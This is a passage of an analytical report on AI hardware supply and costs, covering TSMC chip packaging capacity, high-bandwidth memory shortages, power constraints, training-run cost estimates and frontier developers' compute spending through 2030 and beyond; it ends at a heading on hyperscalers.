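A B200 has two logic dies, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. Side by side they measure 52 by 33 millimetres. Eight memory stacks, each 11 millimetres square, sit in two rows of four along the longer sides, so the whole arrangement measures about 52 by 55 millimetres. A wafer is 300 millimetres across and loses about 3 millimetres at the edge, so 16 of these rectangles fit on a regular grid.

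Epoch estimates that the older kind of CoWoS packaging has a yield of 95–99%, and that the more complex kind used for Blackwell has a somewhat lower yield. At a yield of 92%, each wafer produces 14.7 working B200s. If TSMC packaged 130,000 wafers a month, it would package 1.56 million a year, enough for 23 million B200s. Each B200 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so this would equal 58 million H100-equivalents (H100e) a year.

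Actual output per wafer is well below the 37 H100e in the B200 calculation. Chip makers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, when TSMC could package about 640,000 wafers, which comes to about 20 H100e per wafer. Some capacity stood idle, some chips were still in stock at the end of the year, and many wafers carried slower chips such as Amazon's Trainium2. In 2026 TSMC could package about 1.2 million wafers if capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 a month. Sales of 33 million H100e would then mean about 28 per wafer. At that rate, 130,000 wafers a month would give about 44 million H100e a year, and 200,000 would give about 67 million.

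These results depend on the size of the package, which keeps growing as designers add more logic and memory. Engineers measure it in reticles, one reticle being the area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. The B200's arrangement covers about 3.3. In October Wei said that TSMC was producing packages of 5 reticles in volume and developing sizes of 9 and 14. Simple geometry gives a rough idea of how many would fit on a wafer, again on a regular grid, if the larger ones were square:

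| Package size | Packages per wafer | Share of usable area filled |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 16 | 67% |
| 5 reticles | 12 | 76% |
| 9 reticles | 5 | 57% |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 35% |

Larger packages hold more logic, so fitting fewer on a wafer doesn't necessarily reduce the compute it provides. But the largest packages fit poorly on a round wafer and leave much of it unused. A single fault in a larger package also ruins more silicon and memory. If all chips moved from 3.3-reticle to 14-reticle packages, TSMC would need almost twice as many wafers to package the same amount of silicon, even with perfect yields. If it could stagger the packages to fit three on each wafer, it would still need about a quarter more wafers than it does with 3.3-reticle packages.

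This is one reason TSMC is developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production between 2028 and 2029. If CoPoS succeeds, wafers per month will become a poor measure of packaging capacity.

### Chips or electricity

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies complained more often about electricity than about chips, and Microsoft still called energy its main concern in late 2025. By early 2026, according to CNAS, OpenAI's executives were saying that chips had become the tighter limit, and Wei said the same of the whole industry. Wei sells chips, so he has an interest in telling investors that his customers have enough power. But his customers agreed, and renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, even though much faster chips had since come out.

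TSMC's checks also suggest that power was not limiting chip deployment. It sent teams to look at construction and power supplies at American data centres, and in October it reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. But the limits on power and chip supply are hard to separate entirely, because a company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

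CNAS expected chip supply to remain a tighter limit than power through at least the end of 2026, and potentially for years. A megawatt can run GB200s equivalent to about 1,210 H100s, so the chips sold in 2026 need about 27 gigawatts, around 14 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If packaging reaches 200,000 wafers a month and memory keeps up, each year's chips would need roughly 55 gigawatts of new power at the same efficiency, or about 40 if new chips do a third more work per watt. The first new 3-nanometre factories start production in 2027 and more follow in 2028, so power could plausibly become the tighter limit again around 2028.

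### Growth rates to 2030 and 2036

The table gives three possible paths for capacity, measured in wafers and starting from the end of 2026. The rates are judgements based on the plans and limits described above.

| Capacity | Growth a year, 2026–2030 | Size in 2030 (2026 = 1) | Growth a year, 2030–2036 | Size in 2036 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic, low | 15% | 1.7 | 8% | 2.8 |
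| Leading-edge logic, middle | 25% | 2.4 | 15% | 5.6 |
| Leading-edge logic, high | 30% | 2.9 | 20% | 8.5 |
| Packaging, low | 20% | 2.1 | 8% | 3.3 |
| Packaging, middle | 35% | 3.3 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Packaging, high | 45% | 4.4 | 20% | 13.2 |

For logic, the middle rate assumes that capacity keeps growing at the 25% a year that TSMC showed for 3 and 5 nanometres. The new 2-nanometre lines could push growth higher, but converting older tools offsets part of that. The high rate requires ASML to keep expanding by 30% a year until 2030 and its customers to use every machine. The low rate assumes that demand dips and chipmakers cut their spending, as they did in 2023. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

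Logic capacity probably can't grow by 25% a year for the whole decade. If each unit of capacity keeps costing the same, TSMC's capital spending has to grow as fast as its capacity. Even in the middle case, where growth slows to 15% after 2030, capital spending would reach about $350 billion a year by 2036. For that to be 30% of revenue, TSMC would need sales of nearly $1.2 trillion, more than six times its 2026 sales.

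TSMC has already begun a large increase in packaging capacity. In the middle case, capacity grows by over 50% in 2027, to about 200,000 wafers a month, and by just under 30% a year after that. In the low case, TSMC reaches only about 170,000 wafers a month in 2027, while in the high case capacity keeps growing by more than 40% a year until 2030.

Packaging capacity can grow faster than logic capacity for some years because AI chips can still take a larger share of the wafers. If their use of logic rises in step with packaging, their share of leading-edge wafers would grow from perhaps 15% in 2026 to about 20% in 2030 in the middle case. Logic capacity would be sufficient on average, though not necessarily on the 3-nanometre lines. AI data centres also need a growing number of ordinary processors and networking chips from the same factories.

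In the table, packaging grows no faster than logic after 2030. By then, in the middle case, one year's output of chips would need about 120 gigawatts of power at Blackwell's efficiency, or 60 if efficiency doubled. Chip buyers would probably run short of electricity or money before they ran short of packaging, so TSMC would have little reason to build packaging lines that its customers couldn't use.

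## How long will memory hold back AI chip output?

In 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) overtook packaging as the scarcest input to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American chip designers used over 90% of that year's HBM supply by value. Industry executives disagree about whether memory is still the worst shortage. According to CNAS, on 24 March 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said memory was the bottleneck, while a Broadcom manager blamed TSMC's production capacity. Both may have been right, since each company's main constraint depends on the contracts it has already signed.

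### How memory makers build HBM

HBM uses DRAM, the same kind of working memory found in phones and PCs, but delivers data much faster. The manufacturer stacks thinned DRAM dies, typically 8 or 12, and links them with tiny metal columns running vertically through the silicon. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that the stacks also have extremely wide data paths, so many bits can move at once. An Nvidia H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so it can read all 141 gigabytes in about 30 milliseconds.

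CNAS reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Its vertical columns and wide data paths take up space on every die, leaving less for storing data. Stacking also wastes dies, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of surviving the process, only 78% of 12-layer stacks will work.

A memory maker that switches a production line to HBM gives up three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM, so it has to charge at least three to four times as much per gigabyte of HBM to earn the same from its wafers. Some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025, so AI chip designers now have to pay much more to get memory makers to produce HBM instead. Buyers of phones and PCs pay more too, and CNAS reports that analysts expected higher memory prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by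 13% in 2026.

### Why HBM ran short in 2025

The American designers were making more chips and putting more memory on each one. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the H200 141, the B200 180 and the B300 288. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grows about fourfold a year.

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before American export controls took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. The controls then freed memory that had been going to China for American designers. This was a one-time gain, so further growth has to come from new HBM production.

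The four designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026). HBM's share of component costs probably rose, from an estimated 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. But if every component's cost were at the extreme end of its range, the earlier share could be as high as 62% and the later one as low as 54%. At a 63% share, doubling HBM prices would raise the cost of a chip's components by 63%, while doubling wafer prices would raise it by about 13%.

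### How many chips a year's memory supports

The chips sold in 2025 provided about 13 million H100-equivalents (H100e). A B200 has about 71 gigabytes of HBM per H100e, and an H200 has 141. If most chips fell between these two, the year's output contained roughly 0.9 to 1.8 billion gigabytes. The table shows what a somewhat larger supply of 2 billion gigabytes could support if all of it went into one type of chip and none was wasted.

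| Chip | HBM per chip | Chips from 2 billion GB | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 14.2 million | 14 million H100e |
| B200 | 180 GB | 11.1 million | 28 million H100e |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6.9 million | 18 million H100e |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 6.9 million | About 60 million H100e |

The B300 has more memory than the B200 but about the same 8-bit speed, so switching from the B200 to the B300 reduces the H100e that a given memory supply can support by more than a third. According to Nvidia's specifications, Rubin has as much memory as the B300 but nearly nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, the world's compute measured in H100e could therefore grow much faster than its memory supply.

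This is a one-off gain, and the next version reverses some of it. Nvidia plans to put about 1 terabyte of memory in each Rubin Ultra, so 2 billion gigabytes would be enough for only 2 million chips. Nvidia keeps adding so much scarce memory because inference needs it.

### Memory limits inference more than training

A language model first processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's prompt together. The chips use each parameter they fetch from memory for thousands of tokens, so speed usually depends on how fast they can do arithmetic. Training works in much the same way. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chips must fetch the parameters again, along with stored data about the conversation so far.

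Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates when memory speed limits output for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. If users send prompts of 8,000 tokens and get answers of 1,000, memory speed is the limit until the rack serves about 870 users at once, after which arithmetic is the limit.

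With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only about 130 users, because long prompts take so much arithmetic to process. This figure assumes that the rack processes every prompt from scratch. An agent working through a task in many steps can keep most of the earlier text in memory instead of processing it again, which saves arithmetic but uses more memory.

The H200 gives a fairly clean test of memory's effect, since it uses the same processor die as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It can't do any more arithmetic, yet it serves Meta's Llama 70B model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. That figure is a best case from an investor's website, but it's in line with Epoch's analysis. The 43% increase in bandwidth wouldn't explain all of that speedup. The extra capacity probably helps too, because it lets the chip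 serve more users at once.

Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many AI agents the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run. Because HBM limits chip production, they convert projected HBM shipments into a number of GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek's more efficient V4 Pro. A developer's choice of model can therefore make a bigger difference to how many users it can serve than several years of growth in memory supply.

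A frontier developer has to train models and serve users, and the two are hard to separate because R&D also involves a lot of inference, for example when a model generates training data or practises long tasks. The developer can use older chips with less memory for training and processing prompts, and save the newest for generating answers. If it still runs short, it has to limit usage, raise prices or cut research. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March 2026.

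Developers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 compresses the data it stores about a conversation, which greatly reduces the amount the chips must read but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in one part of the model. In January 2026, Nvidia introduced a storage system that also saves HBM, by holding some of this data outside the chip (TrendForce, 2026).

### Why memory makers are cautious

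Memory makers have gone through many booms and busts. They build factories when prices are high, but the factories take years to finish and often open together after demand has weakened. Prices then collapse. CNAS says that these cycles bankrupted one company after another and cut the industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones today.

The surviving manufacturers were losing money on memory when they cut their investment in 2023 and 2024. In earlier decades, manufacturers could produce much more from existing factories by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but this progress has stalled over the past ten years.

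SK Hynix could now afford to expand much faster. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80% (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, so one quarter's profit would pay for the year's expansion twice over. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker.

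Customers' reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines would therefore help mainly by shifting the risk of a bust to the customers. Anyone who pays for a line will probably want its output, which would help the richest buyers most. Long-term agreements have a similar effect, and SK Hynix has signed agreements covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Developers whose chip designers lack such agreements will have to compete for what is left.

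Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, argues that AI memory is less prone to busts than ordinary memory. Memory makers used to sell the same product to many customers and had to guess how much they would want. Kwak told reporters that customers now help develop the memory from an early stage, so SK Hynix learns sooner how much they will need (황, 2026, *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"*). But customers who plan years ahead can still misjudge their own sales. Investors seem unconvinced, since in late October SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-2026 peak.

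### When the new factories open

In June SK Hynix said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three sites in South Korea over the coming decades. It also moved up the schedule for its Yongin factory cluster by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand it expects (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

SK Hynix is also building a plant in Indiana for more than $4 billion. Its cleanroom should be running in the second half of 2028, and volume production should start in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The plant will stack and package dies from several hundred thousand wafers a year, but those wafers will come from South Korea, so it won't add to the world's DRAM wafer capacity.

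Micron told investors in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and that a second would be running by the end of 2028. Samsung says it will start up another large plant at Pyeongtaek in 2028. A new factory takes a year or more to reach full output, so these plants can add little to chip supply in 2027 but could add substantially more from 2028.

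### 2027, 2028 or 2030

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the HBM bottleneck to last through 2027. Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026) reports that SK Hynix once expected ordinary DRAM to stay tight only until 2028. SK Hynix's Kwak now says the memory shortage could last until the end of 2030. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that Samsung has said 2027 will be worse for DRAM than 2026. In December 2025 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to fall well short of demand "for the foreseeable future".

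The case for a long shortage rests mostly on demand. According to ServerNews' *SK Hynix* (2026), SK Hynix expects AI to make companies more productive and bring in new revenue from software, search and customer service, which would pay for more data centres. Epoch's May analysis gives this some support, since it found that tokens processed were growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold. Epoch calls its demand figures highly uncertain, and companies may use far fewer tokens if prices rise.

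Li and Bye's estimates suggest that weaker demand for chips could end the shortage sooner. If only a fifth of the compute built through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year, but AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices will probably fall, which would narrow the gap, but developers that can't sell what their chips produce will eventually order fewer of them. South Korea's central bank has warned that the country's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than forecast if American technology companies cut their spending.

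SK Hynix sees its customers' orders, so it has better information than outsiders. But it also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they then sign long-term agreements. Its 2030 forecast covers memory in general, and AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for DRAM wafers, so they may get enough HBM well before ordinary memory becomes cheap again.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably remain one of the scarcest inputs to AI chips through 2027, and the shortage will probably begin to ease in 2028 as the new factories increase production. A sharp fall in AI spending could end it earlier. If demand keeps growing as fast as SK Hynix expects, the shortage could last until 2030.

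### Growth in HBM supply to 2036

HBM supply can grow if memory makers produce more DRAM wafers or use a larger share of them for HBM. The table assumes that HBM takes about a fifth of DRAM wafers in 2026 and that the amount of HBM per wafer stays the same. The growth rates and future shares are judgements.

| Case | Growth in DRAM wafers a year, 2026–2030 | HBM's share of wafers in 2030 | HBM supply in 2030 (2026 = 1) | HBM supply in 2036 (2026 = 1) |
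|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 15% | 40% | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| High | 20% | 50% | 5.2 | 15.5 |

In the middle case, HBM supply grows by 37% a year until 2030, about as fast as packaging capacity. After 2030, HBM's share of wafer output stays constant and its supply grows only as fast as wafer output, by 8%, 15% or 20% a year depending on the case. Better stacking yields or denser memory would increase HBM supply in all three cases.

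The number of chips will grow more slowly than the memory supply if designers keep adding memory to each one. If the average chip in 2030 carries twice as much HBM as in 2026, there will be enough memory for only 1.75 times as many chips in the middle case and 1.1 times as many in the low case. In the low case, almost all the growth in compute would have to come from faster chips.

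## What does it cost to stay at the frontier?

The cost of competing at the frontier can mean the cost of the final training run, of all R&D compute (that run and the research around it), or of total compute, which also includes inference. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on its final training runs, so a forecast that is accurate for one of these costs can be far off for another.

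Anthropic appears to spend more on compute for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Research took a larger share in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that a third or less of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in that period went on serving customers.

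### The price of one run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a training run with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Here FLOP is the total number of operations in the run, chip speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so everything before the last multiplication gives the chip-hours, each of which is one chip working for an hour.

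A training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold for a frontier developer, would cost about $940 million using 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 running at 30% of its peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second does about 2.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 470 million chip-hours, priced here at $2 each. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but runs at half the speed, would double the cost to about $1.9 billion.

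Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour, so the 8-bit run could cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. An estimate of a run's cost can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if the number of operations is right.

Reinforcement learning makes the cost even harder to estimate. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, which uses a much smaller share of a chip's arithmetic speed than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu put this share, called utilisation, at 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but at 1–10% in their appendix, so they seem unsure of the figure. It matters a lot, because if a fifth of a run's operations are reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation and the rest run at 30%, the run takes twice as many chip-hours as it would at 30%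 throughout.

Completing a run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would take about 1.95 million H100-equivalents (H100e), since one H100e running at 30% of its 8-bit peak does about 5.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. That is more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI quadruples its compute in 2026, as Epoch expected in May, the run would use a little over a quarter of the new total. At $2 per H100e-hour, it would cost $9.4 billion. Spreading the run over 200 days would halve the number of chips but leave the cost unchanged.

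### What the final run leaves out

R&D compute also covers models that a developer trains but never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all R&D compute spending at three companies. Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language and video models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
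|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D spending from the listing documents. They looked up the models each company released in a period starting one quarter later, since a developer spends the money some months before a release. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the formula above. To see how uncertain the result was, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any FLOP counts the companies hadn't published. In each repetition they gave every model the same utilisation and price, so that errors in those values would not cancel out across models.

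These estimates are very uncertain. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. That is a little too low, because the R&D total still includes video research. Z.ai's share may be lower than 12.3%, since its R&D figure leaves out the hardware it owns. The evidence supports the conclusion that final runs took a small part of R&D compute spending at all three companies, but the estimates are too uncertain, and the companies too few, for the differences between them to be informative.

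Final training runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending. Chips sit idle more often during research, because jobs fail or researchers stop to fix a program, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer useful operations than a dollar spent on final training.

Earlier estimates put the cost of research much lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply about 4 times at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. Some of the gap exists because their figures cover a company's whole R&D bill, which includes research unrelated to its next model. But a developer has to pay for that research too to have a competitive model the year after.

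A newcomer with only enough money for one frontier run would therefore have to choose the model's design and training data without testing them, and would have nothing left if the run went badly. It could skip some experiments by copying what the leaders had found to work. That may be why MiniMax's share is higher, although Z.ai's share doesn't fit this explanation.

Developers also pay for inference. R&D took 50–60% of all compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. If that share holds and final runs take a tenth of R&D spending, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on final runs spends about $10 billion on R&D compute and $17–20 billion on compute in total. Customers' usage fees cover part of the inference bill, but developers have to fund the research in advance.

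Staff are also expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including GPT-4, when equity is counted as pay. At Anthropic in 2025, everything other than compute made up about 30% of expenses.

### Spending triples or quadruples every year

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. The company's accounts, as reported by Sacra, show a similar rate, with spending rising from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026.

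Part of that growth went to higher prices rather than more computing. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of the bill was for compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total bill for the previous quarter at only $5.6 billion. During a shortage, a developer pays extra for chips it didn't book in advance, and a newcomer that has booked none pays extra for all of them.

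OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year from a higher level, to the roughly $50 billion planned for 2026. If its compute grows at a constant percentage rate from 1.74 million to about 7 million H100e over the year, it will average about 3.8 million, at roughly $1.50 per H100e per hour. That is at the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, as expected, because newer chips cost less for their speed. At the same price, Anthropic's third-quarter bill would have paid for about 3 million H100e, or somewhat fewer given what it paid for short-term compute.

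This growth can't last long. If OpenAI's bill tripled every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the whole industry's current rate of capital spending on AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* pointed out that the leading labs' planned spending was already well above their profits in August 2026, so investors could stop funding this growth before chips run short.

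### How two forecasts from 2024 turned out

Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. They counted only electricity and the value the chips lost during the final training run. Chips lose value as better ones come out, at a rate they put at about 28% a year. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware used to train it would have cost $800 million to buy. They extended the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and predicted that a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

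No developer has published the price of a 2026 run, so we can only check the forecast indirectly. On the trend, the largest run at the start of 2025 would cost about $200 million, or about $400 million at cloud rental prices, which give costs about twice as high. OpenAI's final runs for 2024 cost about $480 million at rental prices, but that total covers several models, so its largest run probably cost about what the trend predicts or a little less.

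Suppose that in 2026 OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion on R&D and a tenth of that half on final runs. That would be $2.5 billion for the year, enough for at least one run that costs more than $1 billion in rent. Cottier and colleagues' method gives about half the rental price, so a run that costs $1 billion by their method would cost about $2 billion in rent, nearly all of that money. Their forecast looks roughly right, and it was certainly closer than the one they quoted from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

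Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion on one within the next two years. This forecast was too high. OpenAI's final runs for 2024 cost about $500 million in total. Anthropic spent less than $5 billion on all its R&D compute in 2025, and a $10 billion run would have taken more than half of its total compute spending in the first nine months of 2026.

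But Amodei may have meant everything a developer has to spend to produce a leading model, in which case he was about right. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and clusters of training chips cost billions to buy. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean the cost of the training run itself, and his words do suggest that.

### A forecast for 2030

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and will cost $18–38 billion in 2030. Both 2030 figures assume that the number of operations (FLOP) in a run grows 2.5-fold a year, or 39-fold over the four years. The $18 billion figure is the base case, in which memory prices return to normal from 2028 and the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year. If the memory shortage lasts until 2030, the cost of each operation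 falls by only 10% a year and a run costs $38 billion.

Satoshi Matsuoka works on supercomputers at Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, so he knows the hardware well, but he is less obviously an authority on how AI companies spend their money. He also has his own views on the subject. He has co-written papers that question whether AI needs GPUs at all, and he recommends that Japan concentrate on running open-weight models on its own infrastructure. He developed the paper's quantitative models and drafts with Anthropic's Claude and had OpenAI's ChatGPT review them, and he notes that both companies have a stake in the subject.

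His starting figure is plausible, though he doesn't explain where it comes from. If we extend the 2024 trend to mid-2026 and double the result to allow for rental prices, we get about $1.4 billion. The 25% yearly fall in cost is also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 each year.

The growth in run size is the weakest assumption, because small changes to it have such a large effect. Matsuoka says that his conclusions generally hold if his parameters change by 20%, but the price of a 2030 run doesn't:

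| Yearly growth in FLOP per run | 2030 run if cost per FLOP falls 25% a year | 2030 run if it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | $7.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 2.5 times (Matsuoka) | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| 3.0 times | $38 billion | $80 billion |

He may also underestimate how fast computing gets cheaper. He expects Nvidia's Rubin to cost $72,000 in 2027, compared with $55,000 for a GB300 in 2026. Rubin is about three and a half times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so the price per unit of peak speed would fall by about 60% in one generation. In his base case, a drop that large takes more than three years. Developers won't get the full benefit, because Rubin's memory is only twice as fast as the GB300's, so some of the extra arithmetic speed will go unused. They may also buy more computing as it gets cheaper.

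Chip supply alone wouldn't rule out a run of this size. At $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, $1.5 billion buys about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so a run 39 times as large would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 12 million H100e. That is over a quarter of all the AI compute likely to be running at the end of 2026, but would be a much smaller share by 2030.

The developer's other costs are the larger problem. If it trains one such model a year and final runs still take a tenth of R&D compute spending, it will need $180–380 billion a year for R&D compute alone. OpenAI's R&D compute for 2026 probably costs about $25 billion, so its spending would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2 each year to reach that level by 2030, which is much slower than today's growth. Matsuoka's range is therefore compatible with a sharp slowdown in spending growth.

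### Limits on longer and larger runs

Developers have made training runs bigger partly by making them longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in run size since 2018. But beyond a certain length, a run gives a worse model than a shorter one that starts later.

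Training runs have an optimal length because chips and training methods keep improving while a run is under way. Epoch estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, with a range of 2 to 6. Hardware also improves 1.35-fold a year, so a dollar spent on training goes about four times as far after a year's wait. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date and the developer can't change chips or methods during the run. A run of T years then achieves a result proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T. Starting earlier raises T but means using older technology, and the result is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months.

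Epoch expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation assumes smooth progress, and a developer that can improve its methods during a run could sensibly train for longer.

This limit on run length means developers will need more chips at once, but it won't lower the price of a run of a given size, which depends on chip-hours. While runs are getting 1.4 times as long each year, a developer can use 2.5 times as much FLOP per run with only 1.8 times as much computing speed. Once runs stop getting longer, it needs the full 2.5 times, so it must either buy chips faster or increase the FLOP per run more slowly.

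Diminishing returns could also slow the growth in spending. Researchers have found that language models improve predictably as compute increases, but each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. If the next tenfold increase makes a model only slightly more useful to paying customers, a developer may not earn back the cost. It can then stop increasing its spending without falling behind, as long as its competitors stop too.

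Better algorithms and hardware also quickly make any fixed level of quality cheaper to reach. At Epoch's rates, matching a model that cost $1.5 billion to train would cost about $370 million after one year and $90 million after two. This does little to help a company that has to match the newest models. But if the frontier slowed down, followers would catch up at a small fraction of the leaders' cost.

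### Reinforcement learning and automated research

The shift towards reinforcement learning raises costs. It gives developers another way to use compute to improve a model they have already trained, and each operation costs more because chip utilisation is low. As models take on longer tasks, each attempt also needs more inference before the developer can tell whether it succeeded.

Automated research could raise costs much further. Companies used to be limited by how many good researchers they could hire, and each researcher could use only so much compute. If AI agents can do the work, a developer can add researchers by adding chips. This seems to have begun. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth must slow soon,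 and the agents cost OpenAI less than it charges customers. Even so, agents could come to use a substantial share of OpenAI's R&D compute.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. After reading the whole prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company that believes this has a reason to put every chip it can get into research, even if its current models would sell just as well without that research.

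Agents might also find ways to train models with less compute. That would lower the cost of a given model, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the cost of competing, because a rival with the same methods and more chips would still be ahead. Faster algorithmic progress would also shorten the best length for a training run. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about 4.6, and a developer would need nearly twice as many chips to complete the same number of operations in that time.

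## Which organisations can pay for it?

Three kinds of organisation could pay: hyperscalers that can fund AI from their other businesses, developers that depend on AI revenue and investors' money, and smaller or new companies with little revenue.

### Hyperscalers spend more than they take in

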